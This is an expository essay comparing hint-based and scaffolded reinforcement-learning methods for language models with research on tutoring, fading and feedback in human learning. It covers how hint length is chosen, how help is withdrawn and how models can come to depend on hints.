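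DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, wrote these hints from reference solutions. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NuRL, a method in which the model writes its own hints. Before training, the model sees each problem with its correct answer and explains why the answer is right. It then condenses the explanation into a hint about the knowledge the problem requires, without giving away the answer. If every attempt at a problem fails during training, the model makes a new group of attempts, all but one of them with the hint. The attempt without the hint makes it less likely that the whole group succeeds.

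The gains over ordinary GRPO were small. Across six tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, three models' average scores rose by 1.62, 1.75 and 0.79 percentage points. Hints from OpenAI's o4-mini raised the averages by up to 3.44 points. Trained models did worse when the hints revealed more of the answer, and giving them the full answer hurt performance.

Training with hints raised the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts, while ordinary GRPO did not change it. The GRPO result is consistent with other researchers' argument that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

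### The beginning of a solution

Qu and colleagues give the model the opening of a human-written solution and tell it to continue. For each hard problem, they try openings of several lengths and keep the shortest one that lets the model succeed at least once. Training then uses equal numbers of problems with and without these openings.

After training with hints, the model solved 42.5% of the hard problems at least once in 16 unaided attempts, compared with 32.9% after training on the same problems without hints. It had practised on those problems, but it also did better on new ones. Its success rate was 53.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 49.6% after training without hints, and 37.8% on HMMT, a harder competition, compared with 31.0%.

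The same human solutions made the model worse when the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate them in full. It then solved only 12.4% of the hard problems in 16 attempts, and its AIME score fell to 33.9%, from 48.1% before any training. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons. Mathstral had similar trouble with human-written examples in its prompt. A hint avoids the problem because training reinforces only what the model writes after it.

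It is less obvious why practice with a hint should help a model work without one. Training makes a good continuation more probable given both the problem and the hint, but in the test the model sees only the problem. The researchers' explanation is that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. A model that starts from a partial solution will restate and recheck parts of it, and so pass through stages it could also have reached without the hint. Once it has learned to finish from those stages, it only has to reach one of them on its own to be able to complete the solution.

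To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the partial solution. The model then solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it. A model's success rate with a hint is therefore a poor guide to how much it is learning from the hint.

Li and colleagues also reveal the beginning of a solution, but their method, SEELE, adjusts the length so that the model succeeds about half the time. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem in four rounds of eight. After each round, the program fits a curve to the results so far:

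$$a(h) = b + \frac{1-b}{1+e^{-k(h+\mu)}}$$

Here $a$ is the success rate, $h$ is the share of the solution that the model has seen, $b$ is the chance of guessing correctly, $k$ is how steeply success rises as the hint gets longer, and $\mu$ is the model's ability relative to the problem's difficulty. The program finds the $h$ that should give a 50% success rate and uses it in the next round. The curve comes from item response theory, which test designers use to relate a person's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly.

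The researchers derive the 50% target mathematically. GRPO often includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. They show that with this penalty, one update can reduce the training loss on a problem by at most about $a(1-a)/2\beta$, which is greatest at $a = 1/2$. The actual improvement could be much smaller. However, when they trained a small model with other targets, its results got worse by roughly equal amounts on either side of 50%.

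SEELE raised that model's average on six mathematics tests to 34.2%, compared with 24.2% for ordinary GRPO. Hints of random length gave 32.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on setting the length precisely. The method helped stronger models less. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 68.5% with SEELE and 67.5% with GRPO.

These methods adapt the hint to the model in different ways. Others, such as QuestA, shorten it on a fixed schedule.

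### Wrong answers and new tasks

In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a paper from NVIDIA, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) add whole answers to the prompt. Their method, ZPPO, does this for questions that the student model gets right less than half the time. In one kind of prompt, the student sees a correct answer from a larger teacher model and a wrong one of its own, in random order, and is told that one is right and the other wrong. In the other kind, it sees several of its own wrong answers and is told that they are all wrong. The student then answers afresh, and training uses only what it writes. Hard questions come up again until the student gets them right at least half the time or newer questions replace them.

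The smallest student, with 0.8 billion parameters, improved from 41.0% to 50.3% on 16 tests involving images. When trained using GRPO with the same repetition of hard questions, it reached 45.5%. The 9.3-point gain at this size compares with only 2.8 points for a student with 9 billion parameters.

A student that copied one of the two answers at random would be right half the time. The two-answer prompt could therefore produce the ideal mixture of scores while teaching the student only to choose between answers, which is easier than finding one. The student improved on ordinary test questions, which suggests that it learned more than how to choose.

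*STRETCH the Boundaries* (Yu, Lee and Feng, 2026) trains a single model that alternates between writing tasks and solving them. A frozen copy of the model attempts each new task several times. If a fraction $\hat{p}$ of the attempts succeed, the task earns a reward of $(\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}))^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ controls how sharply the reward falls on either side of a 50% success rate. The model then practises on the tasks it has learned to write.

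Yu and colleagues tested the method on price bargaining and on operations research, where a model must turn a description of limited resources into a program that finds the best way to use them. On one set of operations research problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.6%, compared with 62.4% for the best other method they tried. On a second set, the figures were 55.0% and 54.1%.

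The paper calls the task-writing model a "Scaffolder", but by Greenfield's distinction the method is closer to shaping, since the tasks themselves change.

### Whether the zone of proximal development explains the results

Several of these papers appeal to Vygotsky. Lee and colleagues named their method after his zone of proximal development, and Chen and colleagues compare that zone to the set of problems a model can solve only with a hint. Yu and colleagues describe a "stretch zone" between tasks that are too comfortable and those that are too difficult.

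A problem that a model can solve only with a hint is in its zone of proximal development by Vygotsky's definition. But the argument for a 50% success rate follows from scoring attempts as 1 or 0 and comparing them with their average, not from his theory. The same argument would apply to a program learning to bias a coin. SEELE's derivation and Yu and colleagues' justification for their reward both use the variance of the scores.

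The formula and the zone also select different tasks. Vygotsky's zone depends on two measurements, one with help and one without, whereas $u(p)$ depends on a single success rate. It gives the same value to a problem the model solves half the time alone and to one it solves half the time with a hint but never without one. It also gives the same value to success rates of 1% and 99%. The range of useful tasks also depends on how many attempts the developer can run per problem. For the same model, a problem with a 1% success rate produces a useful group 8% of the time with eight attempts and 47% of the time with 64.

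A different training method would have a different optimum, or none. Imitation does not require the model to succeed, so a demonstration can change a model that has no chance of solving the problem. A child may also learn from an explanation after failing every attempt.

Vygotsky's idea is more relevant to what a learner can do once help is removed. He thought that what a child can do with help today indicates what the child will soon do alone. The formula describes learning only when the hint is present, and *AutoScaffold* acknowledges that its analysis does not model how the improvement transfers to tasks without one. Researchers had to test models without their hints to establish that hints work better when they leave the model something to do. This finding would not surprise teachers, but researchers could not have worked out from the zone of proximal development how much of a solution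 to reveal.

### Hints without an answer key

Scaf-GRPO, SEELE and POPE all need reference solutions, so a person or a stronger model must already be able to do the task. Hints may also fail when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model may then have to learn from the solution directly, despite the damage this did in their experiments.

Self-generated hints reduce what the supervisor has to supply. In NuRL, the supervisor doesn't have to write out solutions or provide a stronger model to produce the hints, but the model still needs the correct answer to work back from. Chen and colleagues had no human answer key for their training questions, so they used answers from DeepSeek-R1 and kept only the questions on which most of o4-mini's attempts agreed with it. In mathematics, two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely arrive at the same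 wrong number, but if both share a misconception, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

Scaffolding doesn't always require a correct solution. Some of ZPPO's prompts contain only wrong answers, and STRETCH needs no solutions for the tasks it writes. With a proof checker, a model could also try hints it invents and keep those that lead to valid proofs, without needing a reference proof.

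All of these methods still need a way to grade attempts. The grades determine which answers go on ZPPO's list of wrong ones and how difficult a task in STRETCH appears to be. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Scaf-GRPO depends on a set of high-quality hints, which take effort to prepare, and that it suits tasks with verifiable solutions better than open-ended ones such as creative writing.

Some of the methods use a model to grade work that a program can't check. In ZPPO, the teacher model grades free-form answers, and in STRETCH, GPT-4o-mini judges the bargaining. Whether two parties have agreed on a price is fairly easy to judge, but on tasks that are hard to judge, the grader's mistakes can make training appear to work.

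Suppose a model cannot solve a task, and the marker accepts one wrong answer in ten. A group of eight attempts will have mixed scores 57% of the time, and training will then reinforce wrong answers. The model would appear to be starting to learn the task. Scaf-GRPO and NuRL would offer no hint for these groups, since they give hints only when the marker rejects every attempt. SEELE would aim for the hint length at which the marker accepts half of the answers, whether or not they are correct.

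The review of the sixty-page safety argument has this problem at both stages. A useful hint would be to check whether the ten studies depend on a common assumption, but a supervisor who could write that hint would already have noticed the assumption. If the model wrote its own hint, it would have to work back from a verdict that somebody believed to be correct. If that verdict came from a reviewer who had missed the assumption, the model might write a hint about the strength of evidence from ten separate studies. More of its attempts would then match the reviewer's verdict, and its success rate would rise from zero towards the method's target of 50%.

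## Withdrawing the support

A learner who does well with help may have learned only to use the help. Researchers on teaching therefore distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, a lasting change in what they can do. Learning shows up only on a later test without the help. A model that practises with hints needs the same kind of test, because people will use it on new problems without supplying half of the solution.

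### Pupils who lost their tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference in nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

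The researchers varied only the practice. Some classes had their notes and textbook. Others could use GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, whose prompt contained the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, and told the model to give hints without revealing the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the following scores as percentages, after adjustment for things like previous grades:

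| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its pupils did about as well in the exam as those who had practised with a textbook. Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

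Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT Base did harm mainly because pupils relied on it and so missed out on practice. It answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, and pupils did much worse in practice on problems where its reasoning tended to be wrong, which suggests that many of them copied its answers. However, the program's errors made little difference to pupils' results on the matching exam problems.

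The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment does not show what pupils remembered weeks later. It also can't show whether GPT Tutor avoided the harm because it had the correct solutions or because it withheld them from pupils.

### Removing steps from a worked solution

A teacher who fades a worked example must decide which step to leave out first. Suppose pupils have read how to find $a$ in $(a+b)/c = d$ by multiplying by $c$ and then subtracting $b$. In backward fading, the next equation shows the multiplication and pupils only subtract, and in the one after that they do both steps. Forward fading leaves out the first step first, so pupils multiply themselves and then read the subtraction.

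Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues (2002) compared backward and forward fading with the usual practice of following a complete example with a complete problem. Fading helped learners with problems similar to those they had practised, but less reliably with different ones. Backward fading seemed to work better than forward fading. In 2004, some of the same researchers controlled the position of the missing steps more carefully and found that the order made no difference. People learned most about the steps they had to fill in.

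Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003) improved results on both kinds of problem by combining backward fading with prompts to identify the principle behind each step. Barbieri and colleagues' meta-analysis found little evidence that such prompts help in general, so they may work better when learners also have to supply some of the steps.

These procedures follow a fixed timetable. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, tested whether adapting the timetable to each learner works better. They ran one laboratory and one classroom experiment with Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides learners through problems. One version of the program faded its worked examples in the same way for everybody, another faded them as each learner came to understand them, and the standard version set only problems. Both experiments provided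 evidence that adaptive fading worked best and problems alone worked worst.

### Whether fading makes a difference

A much larger body of research has found no advantage for fading. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), a meta-analysis by Brian Belland and colleagues, pooled 333 outcomes from 144 experiments. Scaffolding software improved learners' results by $g = 0.46$ on average. The benefit did not depend on whether the software changed the amount of help over time, or on whether any changes followed a timetable, the learner's requests or the learner's performance.

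This is weaker evidence against fading than the size of the meta-analysis suggests. In 216 of the 333 outcomes, the help stayed the same throughout. Just 12 outcomes came from software that only withdrew help, and 43 from software that both added and withdrew it. With so few cases, the meta-analysis could easily miss a moderate difference. It also compares different studies, and many of the programs that responded to performance were intelligent tutoring systems, which differ from simpler software in other ways. Salden and colleagues ran a better test by varying only the fading within one program, but they did so in only two experiments.

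Belland's group had found differences in earlier analyses of fewer studies. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) covered 35 studies with 97 outcomes and found larger effects when software adjusted its help to the learner's performance than when it withdrew help on a fixed timetable. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015) found that fixed fading did worse than no fading at all. The larger analysis found neither difference. Fixed timetables have the poorest record of the options, but the evidence against them has changed each time the researchers added studies.

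The 2017 result is hard to reconcile with expertise reversal, which implies that help should start to harm learners once they no longer need it. Perhaps few of the programs ran long enough for learners to outgrow the help.

Research on movement has produced a similar dispute about feedback. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) had people practise a movement with a lever. They told one group how accurate it had been after every attempt, and the other after only half of its attempts, less often as practice went on. The second group did better on a later test without feedback. According to the guidance hypothesis, people who always get feedback come to rely on it and neglect what they can sense for themselves. Textbooks adopted this as a principle of motor learning, but McKay and colleagues (2022) pooled the experiments in a meta-analysis and could not confirm that less frequent feedback improves retention.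 Many of the experiments were small, and the combined results were compatible with a range of effects, including none.

Even if the guidance hypothesis is right about people, it doesn't apply to a model trained on scores. A person sees the feedback and can lean on it during the next attempt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score never appears in the model's prompt and only determines how training changes the weights. Scoring half as many attempts therefore mostly gives the training less to work with. (Checking a model's work less often once it seems trustworthy is a separate question, about oversight and not about help.)

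### Starting near the end

Developers devised a procedure much like backward fading, called a reverse curriculum, because they needed successes to reinforce. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If it starts with nine steps already done, it succeeds half the time, and training can make the last step reliable. It then starts with eight steps done and again succeeds about half the time, since only the ninth step is still in doubt. This continues until the model starts from the beginning. The practice required grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas with unaided practice it grows exponentially.

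The idea became established in robotics. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes training a robot from starting positions close to its goal, then from increasingly distant ones. The program chose these positions based on how well the robot was doing. The robot learned manipulation tasks that the best methods of the time could not solve.

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) used a reverse curriculum to train an agent on a difficult video game from a recording of one successful game. The researchers found that the recording helped only when they moved the agent's starting point back through it gradually. They also tried a fixed schedule, but got good results on games this hard only by adjusting the starting point to the agent's performance.

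The robotics paper *DiscoDemo* (2026) uses a rule of this kind with 20 demonstrations. The starting point in a demonstration moves earlier once the robot has succeeded in nine of its last ten attempts from that point. About half of the practice begins there and the rest later in the demonstration, where the task is easier. When the robot can complete half of the demonstrations from the beginning, all practice switches to the ordinary task.

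Language models can also start from a partly written solution. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, cut correct solutions at five or six places and trained Llama2-7B to continue from each cut. In one version, the model started with the last cut and moved to earlier ones in stages. Its accuracy fell sharply whenever the starting point moved, perhaps because it had grown too used to the easier stage. Over eight reasoning tasks, this version averaged 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

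Xi and colleagues then dropped the sequence and mixed all the starting points throughout training. This was the best version of their reverse curriculum, raising the average to 65.6%. Most of the gain came from practising with different amounts of help, and very little from withdrawing that help in order.

### Backward fading and reverse curricula compared

For a solution with two steps, the procedures run as follows:

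| Stage | Pupil in backward fading | Model in a reverse curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a complete solution | No equivalent, because there is nothing to score |
| 2 | Gets a new equation with the first step done, and writes the second | Gets a problem with the first step done, and writes the second until it usually succeeds |
| 3 | Gets another equation and writes both steps | Gets the same problem and writes both steps |

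The pupil starts with a worked example and is supposed to learn from reading it. A model in a reverse curriculum is also given the early steps, but reinforcement learning trains it only on what it writes after them, so it learns the first step only at the last stage, when it has to produce that step itself.

The pupil also gets a new equation at each stage, so can't succeed by remembering the previous answer. But a model may practise on the same problem at every stage. If it then solves that problem without help, it may have memorised the answer, so the developer has to test it on other problems.

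Forward fading has no simple equivalent in this kind of training. A teacher can have a pupil do the first step and then show the rest, because the teacher can mark the first step separately. The language models in these experiments are rewarded only for the final answer. If the later steps were already written, that answer would be correct whatever the model wrote for the first step. To train a model in the forward order, a developer would need a way to check individual steps.

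In both cases, the order of withdrawal mattered less than researchers first thought. People learned about the steps they had to fill in, wherever those came in the solution, and Xi and colleagues' model did best with no order. But the explanations may differ, because backward fading is supposed to spare a beginner's working memory, while a reverse curriculum raises the chance of a reward.

### From half of the solution to a quarter

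In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reduced help in a single step. They selected very hard mathematics problems and trained a small model, Nemotron-1.5B, on them, showing it the first half of each solution for the first 100 updates and the first quarter for the next 1,900. The model's average score on five sets of competition problems, given without hints, rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. A model that saw half of each solution throughout training reached 60.3%.

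Li and colleagues' theoretical analysis resembles Qu and colleagues' explanation of why practice with a hint can help a model work without one, but it also shows how large the gain could be. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right once in a thousand attempts, so it solves the whole problem once in a million. If a hint supplies the first half, the model succeeds often enough for training to make the second half reliable, and its chance of solving the problem alone rises to about one in a thousand. This works only if the model has some chance of writing the first half itself, which Li and colleagues assume in their proof.

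The experiment doesn't show that reducing the hint caused the improvement. The better model saw a quarter of the solution for 95% of its training, so it might have done just as well seeing a quarter from the start. Adding a final stage with no hints brought no significant improvement, even though it should have prepared the model best for a test without them.

Other comparisons have been less favourable to QuestA. On the same model and tests, *AutoScaffold* lists 61.1% for QuestA after 1,100 updates and 60.4% for reinforcement learning without hints after 2,000. By those figures, showing half of the solution throughout worked about as well as showing none. The paper discussed next reports an experiment on a different model, in which QuestA averaged 19.5% on mathematics tests and ordinary GRPO averaged 19.7%.

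### Training the model on its own aided answers

A developer can also remove the hint between the model's attempt and the training on it. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, describe a method called RGPO that does this. The model first attempts each problem $x$ without help. If it failed every attempt in the previous pass through the problems, it also gets the beginning of a solution and tries again. The program keeps an aided answer $\tilde{y}$ only if it scores higher than all the unaided ones, and then trains the model on it with the imitation loss

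$$L = -\log p(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

The condition $x$ is the original problem without the hint, so the model learns to give, without help, the answer it gave with the hint. Kutasov and colleagues similarly deleted the extra instructions from their prompts before training on the responses.

The program divides each solution into equal parts. It reveals one more part after a pass in which every attempt failed, and removes one after a pass with at least one success. In an experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO raised the average score on four mathematics tests to 26.8%, compared with 19.7% for GRPO.

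Phan and colleagues also built an artificial task to see why the method works. Each hard problem in it required four difficult decisions with 16 options each, so a model that guessed would get all four right about once in 65,000 attempts. The reference solutions were systematically wrong about three of the eight types of difficult decision. The researchers then tested the trained models on new problems without hints:

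| Training method | Accuracy on new hard problems |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% |
| GRPO with the full solution always in view | 1.0% |
| GRPO plus imitation of the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| RGPO without checking the aided answers | 12.8% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

RGPO kept only about seven aided answers per run, but these were enough to get training started because the same decisions came up in many problems. Without the check, the method did no better than imitating the faulty solutions. The task was designed to bring out these differences, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to real problems. The result does show that when a developer trains a model to do unaided what it did with help, but can't check the answers, the model keeps the errors in the help after the help is withdrawn.

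### Models that depend on hints

In the same simulation, the model that always saw the full solution learned to copy the answer from the end of it. Without the solution, it was right 1% of the time, the same as guessing among 100 possible answers. It did no better on easy problems, though another model trained using GRPO without hints solved 99% of them. In a variant, the model was trained to reproduce, without the hint, the answers it had given when it could see the full solution. It memorised many of the answers, solving 71% of the hard problems it had practised on but only 1% of new ones.

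Phan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real model that worked with images and text. When the model could see full solutions, its training scores rose quickly and its answers shrank to a few words, but it scored poorly without them.

Less revealing help can also create dependence if it is always present. *AutoScaffold* reports an experiment on simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away, in which the help consisted of general strategies. In tests without the strategies, the model succeeded on 86.7% of tasks if it had trained with no help. Its success rate was 93.9% if the strategies had appeared in at most half of its practice, but only 86.0% if they could appear in all of it. Zhang and colleagues had found something similar in mathematics, where giving hints from the start of training removed most of their benefit.

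*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) argues that hints do not make models dependent. The researchers trained some models with fixed hints and others with hints that were gradually withdrawn, then tested both without hints. The models whose hints were withdrawn averaged 62.6%, compared with 60.8% for those with fixed hints. The researchers took this as evidence that models learn general strategies, but a model that had come to depend on fixed hints would also do worse without them. They also deliberately put errors into the hints, and scores fell by at most 3.9 percentage points on one competition test and 2.7 on another set of problems. This is a better argument against dependence, because it shows that the models were evidently not just following the hints.

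The comparison with the Turkish pupils is fairly sound here. Pupils who could ask for the answer practised asking for it, and the model with the full solution practised finding the answer at the end of it, so neither got much practice at the task in the test. This explanation doesn't depend on working memory or anything else that people and models may not share.

### Choosing when to withdraw help

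Developers have picked very different points at which to reduce help. In *DiscoDemo*, the starting point moves back when the robot succeeds 90% of the time. The teacher model in *AutoScaffold* has instructions to start withdrawing its general strategies once the student succeeds more than half the time without them. RGPO takes away part of the hint after a single success. With four unaided attempts at a problem, the hint will tend to shrink once the model's chance of success passes

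$$1 - 2^{-1/4} \approx 16\%$$

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents SAGE, a method that withdraws hints without a preset timetable. SAGE gives hints for a problem only when all attempts in a group receive the same score and so provide no training signal. As the model improves, this happens less often on hard problems and the hints disappear. In *AutoScaffold*'s comparison, SAGE averaged 70.0% on six mathematics tests and ordinary GRPO averaged 68.7%. When a teacher model adjusted the help, the average was 70.1%, practically the same as with SAGE's fixed rule.

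We can't tell from research on people which of these rules is best. Its results on schedules are inconsistent, and the rules for models depend on things like the number of attempts per problem, which have no classroom equivalent. A developer should treat any schedule as a guess and test it on the model being trained.

Testing without the help carries over to AI training, because the only reason for it is that the conditions of practice differ from those of use. A developer should score the model without hints throughout training, on problems it has not practised, and compare it with a model that never had hints. Delaying the test, which is very important in studies of human memory, is unnecessary because a model's weights don't change with time alone, though later training on other tasks can still erode the skill.

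The unaided test still depends on accurate marking, and in all of these experiments the researchers could check whether an attempt had succeeded.

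## Diagnosing the learner and adjusting the help

A tutor can reduce help on a schedule without considering the learner's progress, but a contingent tutor decides how much help to give next based on how well the last help worked.

### The contingent rule

Wood ranks a tutor's help with the block pyramid in five levels, by how much control the tutor takes. At the first level, the tutor gives a general prompt, such as saying that it is the child's turn. At the second, the tutor suggests a specific step, such as finding the next biggest blocks, and at the third, the tutor also points. At the fourth, the tutor narrows the step to a choice between two options, and at the fifth, the tutor demonstrates it. When the child fails, the tutor immediately moves up a level. When the child succeeds, the tutor gives less help the next time.

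The rule is simple but hard to follow, because the tutor has to remember how much help the child had last time and whether it worked. Wood observed that tutors often just repeat what they have said, adding details that make it harder to understand.

### The 1978 experiment and its replication

David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested the contingent rule in 1978 with a block puzzle and 32 children, split into four groups of eight. The tutor demonstrated to one group, only talked to another, alternated between the two with a third, and followed the rule with the fourth. When the children then tried the puzzle alone, the fourth group did much better than the others.

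Hendrick gives the effect sizes as 3.25 to 5.69, compared with about 0.5 for worked examples in mathematics. Even at 3.25, the average child in the contingent group would outscore 99.9% of a comparison group.

Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds in *What it takes to tutor*. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and the people who coded the children's behaviour did not know which instruction each child had received. The tutors kept to their instructions 68.9% of the time, close to the 70% in the 1978 experiment. Children taught by the contingent rule did no better when working alone than the other children. With about 70 children per group, the study could have missed a small benefit, but not one close to the original's size.

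Nienke Smit, who led the replication, suspects that attention was part of the problem. She told Hendrick that many of the children lost interest, that their language ability varied widely, and that older three-year-olds had done much better than younger ones in a pilot. Wood suggested to her that small children's environment has changed a lot since the 1970s. But according to Hendrick, the three comparison groups did about as well in the replication as in 1978, which is hard to explain if children had changed.

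Only the original contingent group stood out. Its eight children tried to put blocks together far more often than children in the replication, and Hendrick suggests that they may have been more motivated. But random assignment is very unlikely to have put such unusually motivated children in one group. If the teaching made no difference, it would produce an effect of 3.25 between two groups of eight in fewer than one experiment in 10,000. The researchers may have run or scored that condition differently in some other way, but nobody has identified how.

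Neither experiment shows what perfect contingency would achieve, because the tutors departed from their instructions about three times in ten. It's also unclear what perfect contingency would be. By 2002, Wood no longer thought deciding when to intervene was straightforward, because nobody can say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle. He was also unsure what counted as failure. If a tutor suggests one step and the child does a different but useful one, the rule seems to call for more help, but Wood would follow the child's lead.

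Wood and Heather Wood tried to avoid the timing problem with a computer tutor for algebra that let pupils choose when to ask for help. The program then based the amount of help on the pupil's recent performance. Pupils who knew less, and so needed help most, were less likely to ask for it after a mistake, even though the program had flagged the error. Some made as many as 30 unsuccessful attempts in a row.

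The effect of contingent help may also depend on how often the teacher intervenes. *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom* (van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 30 Dutch school classes in which 17 of the teachers were trained to give contingent support. The 768 pupils, aged 12 to 15, worked in small groups on a five-lesson project about the European Union. Where groups had long periods of independent work, more contingent support led to higher achievement, after the researchers controlled for the pupils' effort. Where teachers intervened often, less contingent support worked better. This may be because teachers interrupt a group's work each time they check what it understands.

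Van de Pol and colleagues measured how contingent each teacher's support was. The training could influence this but not determine it, so other differences between teachers may have affected the result. The experiment that made the contingent rule famous no longer supports it, but there is still some evidence that adjusting help can benefit people. For example, Cognitive Tutor's adaptive fading did better than fading on a fixed schedule in two experiments.

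### A teacher model that tests its help first

*AutoScaffold* also adjusts help to the learner, but it tests new strategies before using them in training. In the experiment on household tasks, the student was a small language model that typed commands. The teacher was GPT-5.5, which revised the help after every ten training steps. Training began with no strategies in the student's prompts, so the teacher wrote every strategy the student later saw.

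At each revision, the teacher queries the training record and can check whether its last three decisions worked. It then writes or edits strategies for particular types of task.

At step 30 of one run, the student solved only 27.3% of held-out tasks without help. The teacher looked at the statistics and then read failed attempts at the types of task the student did worst on. When the student had to heat something, it kept going to the coffee machine or the stove and never to the microwave, the only appliance that works. When it had to examine an object under a lamp, it repeated a command that the simulation rejects and never switched the lamp on. When it had to put two objects in the same place, it moved only one or tried to move both at once.

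The teacher wrote a short strategy for each problem. For heating, it told the student to ignore the coffee machine and the stove, take the object to the microwave and then put it where it belonged. The system then tried the student on 30 held-out tasks of each type under different conditions:

| Type of task | Success with no strategy | With the old strategy | With the new strategy | Teacher's decision |
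|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 6.7% | 30.0% | 40.0% | Adopt |
| Using a lamp | 26.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | Adopt |
| Placing two objects | 13.3% | None existed | 10.0% | Drop |

By the next revision, the student's success without help had risen from 6.2% to 16.7% on heating tasks and from 19.6% to 34.7% on lamp tasks. It had also more than doubled on cleaning tasks, even though the teacher had not changed the strategy for those, so ordinary practice probably explains some of the improvement. The teacher removed the heating and lamp strategies a few revisions later, when they no longer helped.

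Students trained this way ended 7.2 percentage points above those trained with no help. When the researchers used every strategy the teacher wrote without testing it first, the success rate fell by 14.1 points to 79.8%. A bad strategy affects a whole type of task for ten training steps before the teacher can change it, so strategies that only sounded sensible did more harm than good overall.

The tests are rough. The strategy for placing two objects failed its test because the student completed three tasks with it and four without it, a difference that could easily have been luck. Tests this small may be useful mainly for catching strategies that make the student perform much worse.

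The teacher also needed to choose its own evidence. When it received only a fixed sample of failed attempts and had no memory of its earlier decisions, the student ended at 85.3%, slightly below training without help. With a fixed collection of strategies from another project, the student ended at 78.6%, 8.1 points below training without help. That collection was not written for this student, so the harm could have come from never revising the help, from starting with unsuitable help, or from both.

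A better test of revision compared copies of the same student. At several points between steps 20 and 80, the researchers trained one copy with the revised strategies, one with the previous strategies and one without any strategies. After 20 more steps, the copy with the revised strategies always performed best.

### Adjusting help by rule

Much of this adjustment doesn't require a teacher model. SAGE, the method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, uses a rule very close to the one Wood proposed. If every unaided attempt at a problem fails, the model gets a hint at the first of three levels of detail, and the hint moves up a level each time all the model's attempts fail. The next time the problem comes up, the model starts without a hint again. The model writes these hints itself by turning a reference solution into a plan.

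SAGE improved average scores on mathematics tests by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the model. In a separate experiment on very hard problems, adjusting the level of detail in the hints gave 59.2%, compared with 58.3% when it stayed fixed. Keeping the hints up to date seems to have mattered more. Hints the model rewrote during training gave scores 2.0 points higher than hints chosen from ten it had written beforehand.

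The repeated attempts are slow, and for one model SAGE took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training. A faster version chooses the level from the model's success rate in the previous pass through the problems. It took 1.2 times as long as ordinary training but lost some of the gain.

In mathematics, where the teacher model in *AutoScaffold* did about as well as SAGE, many of its decisions resembled a rule. At one revision, it revealed another 10 to 20 percentage points of the solution to problems on which every attempt had failed, if there was room. It revealed 10 points less on problems the student always solved. A teacher model may be more valuable when the student needs to be told about a specific mistake, such as using the wrong appliance, but nobody has compared SAGE with a teacher model on household tasks.

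### Adjustment in children and in models

The evidence for adjusting help is now better in models than in the experiment on children that made the idea famous. *AutoScaffold* cites the 1976 tutoring paper for the principle of matching support to the learner. But it compares versions of the help and measures what the student could do afterwards, so its results do not depend on the principle being right about children.

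A developer can copy a model and give each copy a different hint to compare the results. A human tutor can't run this test, because a child who has heard one hint can't go back to not having heard it. The developer also has a separate reason to adjust help, since reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures, whether or not children's learning does.

### When nobody can mark the answers

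All of these adjustments are based on marked attempts. Without marks, the teacher could still have detected that the simulation rejected the student's commands, but it could not have calculated success rates or tested its new strategies. On tasks that people cannot reliably judge, developers have therefore looked for signals in the model's own behaviour, such as how confident it is in an answer or how often separate attempts agree.

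Either signal could help with diagnosis. If a model gives eight different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least seven must be wrong. But eight identical answers may all be wrong. A student that always tried to heat things on the stove would appear to have mastered the task, and a rule based on agreement would withdraw its help.

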